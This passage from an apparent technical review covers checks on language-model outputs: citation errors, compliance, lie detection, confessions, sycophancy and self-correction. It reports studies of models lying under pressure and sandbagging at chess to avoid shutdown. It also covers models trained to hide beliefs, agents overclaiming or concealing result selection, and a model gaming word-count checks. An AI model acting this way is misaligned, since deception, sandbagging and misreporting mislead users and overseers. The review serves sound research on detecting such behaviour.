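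None of these studies tests copyright, but the same steps suggest where a self-check would fail. A verifier may recognise a famous song lyric because it learned the lyric in training. It can't recognise a passage it didn't retain from training, even if the generator copied it word for word. A program that compares the reply with a collection of protected works can find close copies only of works in that collection. Whether a copy is lawful depends on licences, how much of the work it uses, its purpose, and exceptions that differ between countries. Developers can supply the licence terms, but a verifier prompted only with "Does this infringe copyright?" has to guess the rest.

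### Invented citations

A legal reply can also cite a case that doesn't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default model the same 92 requests for legal documents. Around 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented, compared with 1.2% from GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. These percentages include citations to cases that don't exist or whose names don't match the reference, but not citations to real cases that don't support the claim.

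As with other facts, the natural remedy is to search a database, here a legal one. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had models look for them. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 of 55.0 implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. It caught just 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because the sources it could reach often lacked page numbers.

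*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that when researchers check citations by looking them up in a reference database, the database's coverage determines the error rate they report. A real but obscure case that is missing from the database would look invented.

It is harder to check whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a passage from a court opinion or a brief and the text of the source it cited. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic, even if it didn't support the claim.

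With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, compared with 48.5% without it, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Explicitly telling models to check that the cited page supports the claim raised recall by 10–28 percentage points in court opinions, but also led them to reject more valid citations. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time on a small sample, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim.

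These errors matter because a single unsupported statement can change a legal analysis while still sounding plausible, as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out. Developers should use a program to confirm that each cited case exists and to retrieve the cited page. The verifier can then compare the page with the claim, though these results suggest it will miss many subtle mismatches.

### An investment suggestion with and without the rule

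Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that she has €10,000 to invest, and it replies: "Our Balanced Fund has grown 7% a year over the past five years. Past growth doesn't guarantee future returns. I think it would suit you well." The bank wants to check this reply against a hypothetical rule with two requirements. A message that mentions a fund's past growth must give figures for at least ten years, and the bank must record a customer's tolerance for risk before recommending a product.

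Without the rule, a verifier can only check whether the reply generally looks like a lawful financial message. The reply makes no promises and includes the usual warning, so the verifier would probably pass it. The reply also wouldn't clearly fall under FinGuard's definition of misleading marketing, which covers false promotion and hidden risks.

Given the rule, the verifier can detect that five years of figures are too few, so the reply fails the first requirement. The reply doesn't show whether the bank recorded the customer's risk tolerance, so the verifier should answer "cannot tell" on that requirement, and a program should look up the customer's record. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), which describes a compliance checker for Canada and Quebec, treats this division of work between the model and the surrounding code as a decision designers need to make explicitly.

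*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* also describes the model as useful only if it ties its judgement to the source text, so the bank's verifier should name the requirement that the reply breaks.

The bank can then test whether the verdict depends on the rule by changing "ten years" to "five years" and leaving the reply alone. The correct verdict on the first requirement changes from fail to pass. If the developers delete the rule, the correct verdict is "cannot tell". These changes are more informative than swapping in an unrelated rule, because the developers know the correct verdict each time. If the verifier gives the same verdict for all three versions, it isn't using the rule, even if it scores well on ordinary cases.

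The test set should contain a few dozen such replies, written by the bank's own chatbot and covering each requirement. It should also include some obvious violations, such as "You are guaranteed 7% a year", but the developers should report the results on those separately, because a verifier can catch them without reading the rule. A high score on them could hide the verifier's failure on the ten-year requirement.

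## Honesty

A chatbot that gives false advice may be mistaken or lying. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might tell a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine. If it gives the same answer whenever anyone asks, it is wrong but honest. If it warns against ibuprofen when asked plainly, and says "fine" only when its instructions tell it to promote ibuprofen, it is lying. The reply can be the same in both cases, so a verifier can't tell them apart from the reply alone. Checking the drug's leaflet would show only that the advice is false.

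### Asking neutrally and under pressure

To lie is to state something one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this definition into a test with 1,500 examples. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another one, so they don't have to settle whether models believe things as people do. Each example has three steps:

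1. The model answers under pressure, in a situation where the truth conflicts with some other aim. For example, it might have to protect a client's public image.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. An LLM judge works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers.

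Applied to the pharmacy, the method would give these results:

| Asked neutrally | Asked under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "They are not safe together" | "They are safe together" | Lie |
| "They are safe together" | "They are safe together" | Honest but wrong |
| "They are not safe together" | "Everyone is different" | Evasion |
| Answers vary | "They are safe together" | No belief, so not a lie |

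*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to stand by a falsehood it has already told and asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Among ten leading models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Many of the remaining responses were evasive, and no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases.

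Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A high score on a test of factual knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model will answer honestly.

MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so it would not count a reply that recommends ibuprofen but omits the warning about warfarin. The pressure in its prompts may also change more than the model's willingness to tell the truth. A model that plays a publicist may be acting a part. Some prompts could also change the answer the model would give to a neutral question, so Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present new evidence. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

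### What a model could know about its own lies

The model that wrote a reply might be best placed to judge whether it was a lie, because it can report what it answers when it isn't under pressure. If asked in the same conversation, the model can also draw on its internal activity from writing the reply, including anything it didn't put into words. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) see this as a possible advantage over an outside monitor in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, but they had not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on those of other models.

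After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied. The question was meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This figure doesn't show how many of the errors were lies it denied and how many were honest answers it called lies.

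A model's stated confidence can also reveal a lie. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three open models rate how likely each of their answers was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. The models often rated deceptive answers higher for defensibility than for truth. A low truth rating identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it had not. The truth ratings stayed low when the model saw only the question and the answer in a new conversation. The model may therefore have been judging again whether the answer was true, which another model with the same knowledge could do equally well.

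A model's rating of how likely its answer is to be true can be unreliable when training has taught the model to give false answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that answered falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true.

The model could also be the least reliable source on whether its own answer was honest. Whatever led it to give a false answer may also lead it to deny having done so. For example, an instruction to protect a company's image still applies when a user asks whether the answer was true. Models also tend to be lenient towards their own work. And if a model has no access to what caused its reply, it can't report the cause even when it has no reason to hide it.

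### Asking "Did you lie?"

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested self-reports on a much wider range of lies. Its dataset contains about 200,000 examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. In one setting, the system prompt told a chess-playing model that its developers would shut it down if its rating rose above a limit, and the model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) by choosing a worse move. Other settings led models to contradict facts they had stated correctly, change their answers to suit a user, or give false reasons for a choice.

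Large models could often identify these lies without extra training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models scored close to chance.

Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when someone addresses it directly. But the prompts also differed in answer format. The basic first-person question required a one-letter answer, while the third-person version let the model explain itself before giving a score from 1 to 100. Reasoning and a finer scale could both raise AUROC, whoever the question was about.

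The scores also depend on labels that were hard to get right. The researchers first labelled examples by simple signs, such as a changed answer. GPT-5 then reviewed these labels with access to the correct answers and other details of each case, and about a quarter of them changed. In a check of ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a person on 80% of the factual lies and 70% of the false explanations. Because GPT-5 judged transcripts much as the tested models did, some of the models' apparent success may come from making the same errors as GPT-5.

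Training a model to detect its own lies worked well only for the kinds of lie in the training data. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie categories to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the trained categories but reached only 0.70–0.75 for new ones, barely better than prompting alone. More variety in the training data did not help. A detector trained on one form of claimed inability could recognise another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of lie but little about lying in general.

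There may be no general pattern for such a detector to learn. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning the models had generated. This usually affected later behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted facts a model had already learned led to only slightly more dishonesty on unrelated tasks. If models don't acquire a general disposition to deceive, their lies may have little in common.

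### Censored models

Lies that researchers provoke may differ from those that occur in ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies open Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often refuse or make false claims, but sometimes answer accurately.

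The researchers tested two of these models on 90 questions and compared the responses with more than 1,500 facts. They then had each model check its own responses in two ways. In one, they presented the response as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, which they called confession, they asked the model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased.

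When the response appeared to come from another model, both censored models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that had supplied the reference facts. Confession worked for Qwen3-32B but produced more false alarms. It failed for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which admitted to faults more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. These results support the third-person finding from Hopkins and colleagues with unprompted lies.

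The test was somewhat easier because it left out responses that scored well on one measure of truthfulness and badly on another. The questions were also about accuracy, so catching a false response shows dishonesty only if the model knew the truth. There is good evidence that it often did. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, which could not have taught it the reference facts, the smaller model revealed 73% of those facts over ten attempts, up from 26%.

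This is a reason for the pharmacy to have the chatbot check each reply in a new conversation, without being told who wrote it, as for other norms. The chatbot might then recognise that recommending ibuprofen was dangerous, even if its instructions had led it to do so. But this would check only the medical claim, and checking the claim about the prescribing information would still require a record of the chatbot's actions.

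### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to make a model's reports on its own outputs more reliable by rewarding it for admitting faults. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method, which was tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model then lists the instructions and aims that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

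During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

A model might learn to deceive the confession judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that this is less likely because admitting a fault is easier than covering it up. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more on average. Denying the trick in its confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model could instead admit the trick and show exactly how it worked. If the judge accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more. The judge's task is also easier, because it only has to confirm an admitted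 fault instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

The argument is weaker for subtle faults. If the judge would accept an honest account only 40% of the time and a denial 50% of the time, denying the fault earns more reward. A model might also learn to admit minor faults that the judge can easily confirm but leave out a serious one that the judge would miss.

OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the word limits. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. The confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had met the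 limits, so the model had not learned to confess to a failure every time.

This is good evidence for the argument, but word counts are a favourable test case. The model had already noted in its reasoning that exact counts were difficult, and the judge could easily confirm a specific admission. It is less clear that confessions would improve in the same way for a fault that a judge can't verify even after someone points it out.

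Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where it complied. The model would have confessed to 89% of its violations if it had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, but to only 56% if it had done so in 10%.

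Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction out of confusion than to breaking one deliberately. Almost all of the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't detected. The pharmacy's chatbot might therefore report that it never opened the prescribing information but fail to detect that its advice about warfarin is wrong, so the facts would still need to be checked.

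It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions at that stage either. The training may instead have made the model more thorough or better at recognising violations. Those changes would be useful to a developer, but they would not show that the method works on a model that would otherwise hide its faults.

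Asking the model a specific question after it finishes its answer is probably a safer way to get a confession than adding a field for "problems" to the answer itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examines a self-report that a prompt requests and the model produces in the same generation as its answer. As the title indicates, this self-report mirrored the answer's account.

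*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the reporting behaviour separate from the rest of the model by putting it in a small set of additional weights. These weights are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the model to report can't make that answer worse. The paper also describes earlier work in which training a model to admit simple factual mistakes made it more willing to reveal hidden aims.

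### Lies that come from training

Most of these tests use prompts to make models lie. A model might instead learn to lie in training, and then nothing in the conversation would reveal it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute compared the two situations by testing lie detectors on 31 open models that they prompted to lie and 13 that they trained to hide something.

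One model learned to assume that the user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly whether it knew the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then replied that it had no such information. Other models secretly underperformed in mathematics or invented citations.

Cooney and colleagues checked that these models held the beliefs they denied. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief, then tested some of the models on new tasks where it would matter. The two versions of the model built to hide a user's gender applied their assumption about it in an average of 60% and 78% of new cases. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of models trained to hide something. A model that has only learned to give a false response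 to a certain question isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag it may be right.

Three of the detectors did not read the model's reasoning. Two of them were probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activity while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
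| Did-You-Lie probe | Activity when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the drop comes from poorly placed thresholds. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which did not suit the new cases. The Apollo probe performed close to chance on trained lies, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still contained some information. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when the researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, so training probably caused most of that probe's decline.

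The fourth detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read both the reasoning and the reply. It reached 0.82 on trained lies, but the comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. A model that lied without mentioning it in its reasoning would be harder to catch. Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning could remove the same evidence.

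Even so, reading the reasoning is the best of these options when it is available. An outside judge can also compare the reply with the rest of the transcript and use its own knowledge to estimate what the model knew. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, identifies both as strengths. Each of the five probes tested there gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, with honest responses getting higher scores for lying than dishonest ones.

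### False confessions

A model that readily admits to lying will appear to have high recall, so developers also need to question models that have nothing to admit. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal them, and attempts to game evaluations. It falsely confessed on 17–27% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Researchers have built many test models for lie detection on this model, so some of those models' confessions may also be false.

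A detailed confession can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted misbehaviour gave a specific account of troubling aims, such as maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on the question. An investigator who questioned only the suspect model could not have known that such an account was invented.

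Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies contain a lie, and its self-reports flag 90% of those replies but also 17% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 replies, the self-reports would flag about 185, of which only 18 would contain lies. The 17% is Llama's lower rate, which came from questions about hidden aims, and a current model asked about a particular reply might do much better. Developers can measure how often their model flags honest replies by asking it the same question about replies they know to be honest.

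### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. A user might write, "I've always taken ibuprofen with my warfarin and it's been fine, so I can carry on, right?" A sycophantic chatbot would agree, even if it would warn against the combination when asked a neutral question.

This fits the definition of a lie if the chatbot's belief stayed the same. But the customer's message might have changed what the chatbot would conclude, or the chatbot might have been unsure and based its answer on the wording. Hopkins and colleagues compare some cases of sycophancy to a stick insect, which misleads predators without planning to.

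Researchers can also mistake random variation for sycophancy. Suppose adding the user's opinion to 100 questions moves 12 answers towards that opinion and 9 away from it. Counting all 12 would greatly overstate the opinion's effect, since about 9 changes in each direction could have happened by chance. Hopkins and colleagues found that counting every changed answer had produced many false labels of sycophancy. In a related setting, where a prompt presented a user's message as the model's own, 46% of the labels changed on review.

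If the model checks its reply in the original conversation, the context still includes the customer's opinion, which may have influenced the reply. Pasting the customer's message into a new conversation could lead the verifier to agree with that opinion too. The developers should have the verifier answer a neutral version of the question, such as "Can someone on warfarin take ibuprofen?", and compare that answer with the reply. The neutral version should keep essential facts, such as the customer's use of warfarin.

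Asking the question several times with and without the opinion would show whether the opinion has a consistent effect. If the chatbot gives the warning in 19 of 20 trials without the opinion but only 8 of 20 with it, the difference is unlikely to be random. The developers can then conclude that the wording matters without deciding whether the chatbot meant to mislead anyone.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

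A language model can also give a false account of why it reached an answer. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by showing models multiple-choice questions in which a star marked the correct option. They then put the star next to a wrong option and asked the model to explain its choice. In one question about recording the size, number and weight of fish, a model had correctly chosen "a chart". With the star next to "a graph", it chose that and explained that a graph was the best way to compare measurements, without mentioning the star.

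The explanation misstated what had changed the answer, but the model may not have been hiding anything. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that one process may have selected the starred answer while another wrote an explanation from the content of the question. If the second process received no information about the star's influence, the model could not report it. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis. It would also explain why training a model to admit such lies didn't work well, since the model couldn't detect what it was being trained to report.

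Written reasoning can also omit the cause of an answer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two 2023 studies which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. But reasoning written before an answer may still contain evidence that a later account leaves out. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias from a model's reasoning or from its later confession. The monitor often did worse with the confession, although confessions sometimes helped. The researchers note that confessions were designed to report wrongdoing, which is a different task.

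Developers can test for a suspected cause without relying on either account. If they think a star influenced the answer, they can remove the star and ask again. This shows whether the star mattered, but it works only for causes someone has thought to test.

### Concealing and being unable to see

Some failures look like concealment because the model has the information and gives it under other conditions, as with the lies in MASK and the censored answers about Chinese politics. *Beyond fabrication* also describes research agents that trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it.

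"Conceals" may still suggest too much planning. An agent that omits a problem from its report might be following the usual style of reports, in which people describe what worked. The information is still available, so a developer may be able to get it by asking a different question.

Other failures suggest that the model lacks access to the information it is supposed to report. Examples include the explanations that omit the star and the violations that OpenAI's model missed because it was confused. False confessions are another example, since a model with reliable access to its own aims should not confess to aims it doesn't have. Rewarding honesty or removing pressure won't supply the missing information in these cases.

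Evidence on how well models know their own tendencies is mixed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general. The models then rated themselves as more harmful, without being shown examples of their behaviour. Across 15 versions, these ratings correlated at 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

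However, the ratings were too favourable after the researchers tried to undo the damage. In the trivia models, further training on correct answers lowered average harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The harmfulness scores used the worst of ten replies to each prompt, which may account for some of the gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted what they did, even in scenarios that closely matched the descriptions. A model's rating of itself might help developers notice a large change, but it is weak evidence that the model is now safe.

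The most direct test of whether a model is concealing something is to change the conditions and see whether the information appears. Developers can ask again in a new conversation, present the model's reply as someone else's, or remove the instruction that created the pressure. If the model then gives the right answer, it had the knowledge. If it doesn't, it might lack the knowledge or still be withholding it.

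In the pharmacy's original reply, the claim "I have checked the current prescribing information" is the easiest part to test. The developers should compare it with the log, because an agent's own account of its work can be badly wrong. The experiment in which agents skipped required files comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Depending on the model, 59–96% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

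The developers can test whether the chatbot believed its advice by asking it in several new conversations whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Consistent warnings would show that it had the correct information and that something in the original conversation changed its answer. If they suspect an instruction to promote ibuprofen, they can rerun the conversation without that instruction. A change from "yes" to "no" that persists over repeated trials would show that the instruction influenced the advice, whatever reason the chatbot gives.

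## Repairing the output and bringing in outside signals

A chatbot that correctly judges its ibuprofen advice to a customer on warfarin to be unsafe still has to write a better reply. If it notes only that the advice "could be more careful", it may add a polite warning and keep the recommended dose. The new reply may also introduce another fault, such as telling the customer to stop taking warfarin. If the chatbot wrongly judges a safe reply to be unsafe, it may replace sound advice with bad advice.

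### What a model needs to know before revising

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much a revision depends on the critique. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could then revise their answers up to four times.

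Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the problems at first. After revising, it passed 31.3% with no guidance, 75.8% with the whole checklist, and 94.7% when the researchers told it which items it had failed. Across all the models, revising without guidance changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points.

So Gemini could find and repair many of its own faults once it knew what a good answer should contain. The two higher figures are somewhat inflated, because most of the checklists came from reference answers and an item may reveal part of the answer. When models saw only half of the items, they corrected those and mostly missed the rest. If a critique mentions only the missing warning about bleeding, the model will probably leave any other faults uncorrected.

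Developers can make critiques less vague by limiting what the critic may report. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the prompt allows the critic to flag an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and otherwise requires it to reply that it found no errors. The prompt also rules out comments on style, so a check on tone would need a different rule, such as requiring the critic to quote the curt sentence.

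Repeated revision can also do more harm than good. In DeepSeek-R1's second round of revisions on RefineBench, changes from correct to incorrect (19.1%) outnumbered changes from incorrect to correct (8.1%). The model also reasoned much less after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

### The dispute over intrinsic self-correction

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its output using only information it already has. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They also repeated the method of some earlier studies, which used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

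| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The earlier method cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, and it can produce large gains without any skill at judging. Suppose that for each five-option common-sense question GPT-3.5 got wrong, a program tried up to two of the remaining four options at random, stopping if it found the right one. It would fix half of the wrong answers and reach about 88%, nearly as high as the 89.7% in the table.

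Huang and colleagues found two other ways studies had overstated the gains. Some gave the model clearer instructions for the revision than for the first draft. In a writing task from Self-Refine that required the model to use a list of concepts, stating this requirement clearly at the start raised the first draft's score to 81.8%, and revising then lowered it to 75.1%. Other studies compared methods that used different amounts of computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems, using nine responses per problem, they reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

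Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into conditions for a fair test. The first draft should be written with all the information available to the revision, except information that can't exist yet. A test is therefore unfair if the system searches the web only when revising, because it could have searched before drafting. Running the model's own code during revision is fair, because the code doesn't exist until the model writes it.

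Under these conditions, they found that prompting alone worked only for tasks with unusually easy checks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately, or combining four given numbers to make 24, where it can check the arithmetic. Training could also produce self-correction, but the successful studies often used more than 100,000 examples. In many studies of harmful replies, the initial prompt never asked for a harmless reply, so a developer should try that before adding a revision step.

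*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* argues that self-correction works if the review prompt is neutral and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is zero. That study covered four models and six datasets, without error bars. But Huang and colleagues had already met both conditions with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, using a prompt telling the model to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews, so these conditions aren't sufficient.

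The evidence of harm is weaker for GPT-4 Turbo. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two reviews, a difference of three questions out of 200, and by only one question when the prompt was worded differently. These results are better evidence that the reviews didn't help than that they made the answers worse.

### How far the older result still holds

Some later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods across models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. On average, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% in competition mathematics and from 80.0% to 81.1% on common-sense questions.

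The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. This gain is hard to take at face value because the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and an initial accuracy below that suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted answers. Each dataset also had only about 100 questions, and the paper's text and main table give different GPQA gains for one method.

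Tie and colleagues also report how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones, which makes it possible to estimate when revising is worthwhile. If a share a of first answers is right, and revising corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, then

accuracy after revising = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Revising every answer helps only if the share of first answers that are right is below c ÷ (c + s), where c is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and s is the share of right answers it spoils. With Chain-of-Verification, in which the model asks and answers questions about its own draft, Claude corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, so revising helps only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right. With RARR, which searches for evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the limit is about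 91%.

If a chatbot meets a norm in 98% of its replies, revising every reply at the Chain-of-Verification rates would lower that to about 91%. The rates came from difficult questions, so a model might spoil fewer easy answers. Even so, a chatbot that usually complies should revise only the replies that a check has flagged.

Models trained to reason gain less from a separate review, probably because they already check their work while answering. DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most of CorrectBench's tests of intrinsic correction. In RefineBench, GPT-5 improved only from 27.5% to 29.1%. Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but GPT-5 did poorly. Lee and colleagues don't establish why the models differed.

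Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a clearer success in *Knowing When to Critique*. They argue that models over-correct when the same step both assesses an answer and rewrites it. In their system, one call to the model writes an answer, a second assesses it without rewriting, a third critiques it in light of that assessment, and a fourth combines the results. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 94.3% to 98.8%. A rival method that combined several simulated experts lowered it to 85.2%. But the questions have been public for years and GPT-4o judged the answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a company's own replies.

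Models can also correct themselves before they finish answering. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models not specially trained to reason could recover within the same response. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to find and fix problems in its mathematical proofs before submitting them. A second check reviews the verifier's criticisms, which greatly reduces the number of faults the verifier invents.

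The older result therefore holds in a weaker form. Current reasoning models don't usually get much worse when they review their work, and some methods and training do improve the results. But a general request to "check and improve" is still an unreliable way to repair an output, at least for models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models may do better, so developers should compare first drafts with revisions on their own task.

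### Matching the signal to the fault

An outside signal helps only if it supplies what the model lacks. A second model, for example, may judge the ibuprofen reply less leniently, but it can't check whether the chatbot opened the prescribing information.

| Cause of the fault | Useful signal | Main cost | How the signal can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated fact or rule | Retrieved document | Searching, and keeping the documents current | The search finds the wrong passage or nothing |
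| Miscounting, faulty code or a false claim about an action | Program, test or log | Writing the test and keeping records | The test covers the wrong rule, or the log is incomplete |
| Leniency towards the model's own work | Another model | At least one more model call per reply | Both models make the same mistake |
| Contested standard | People with relevant expertise | Time and money | People disagree or overlook faults |

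CorrectBench compares one method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, accuracy started at 80.8%. It fell to 69.5% when models reflected without tools and rose to 88.0% when they reflected with them. This shows that reflection was a poor substitute for the missing information. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, the gain with tools doesn't prove that reflection was valuable, since the models might have done just as well by searching before they answered.

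Answering with retrieval requires more computation. On 150 competition mathematics problems, RATT, a method that retrieves information while reasoning, used three model calls and about 2,200 tokens per problem, compared with one call and 800 tokens for a plain answer. Its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 68.5% for plain answers. Tie and colleagues attributed 14.6% of the failed corrections they classified to too much searching, 32.9% to slips in reasoning and 22.0% to false or outdated facts.

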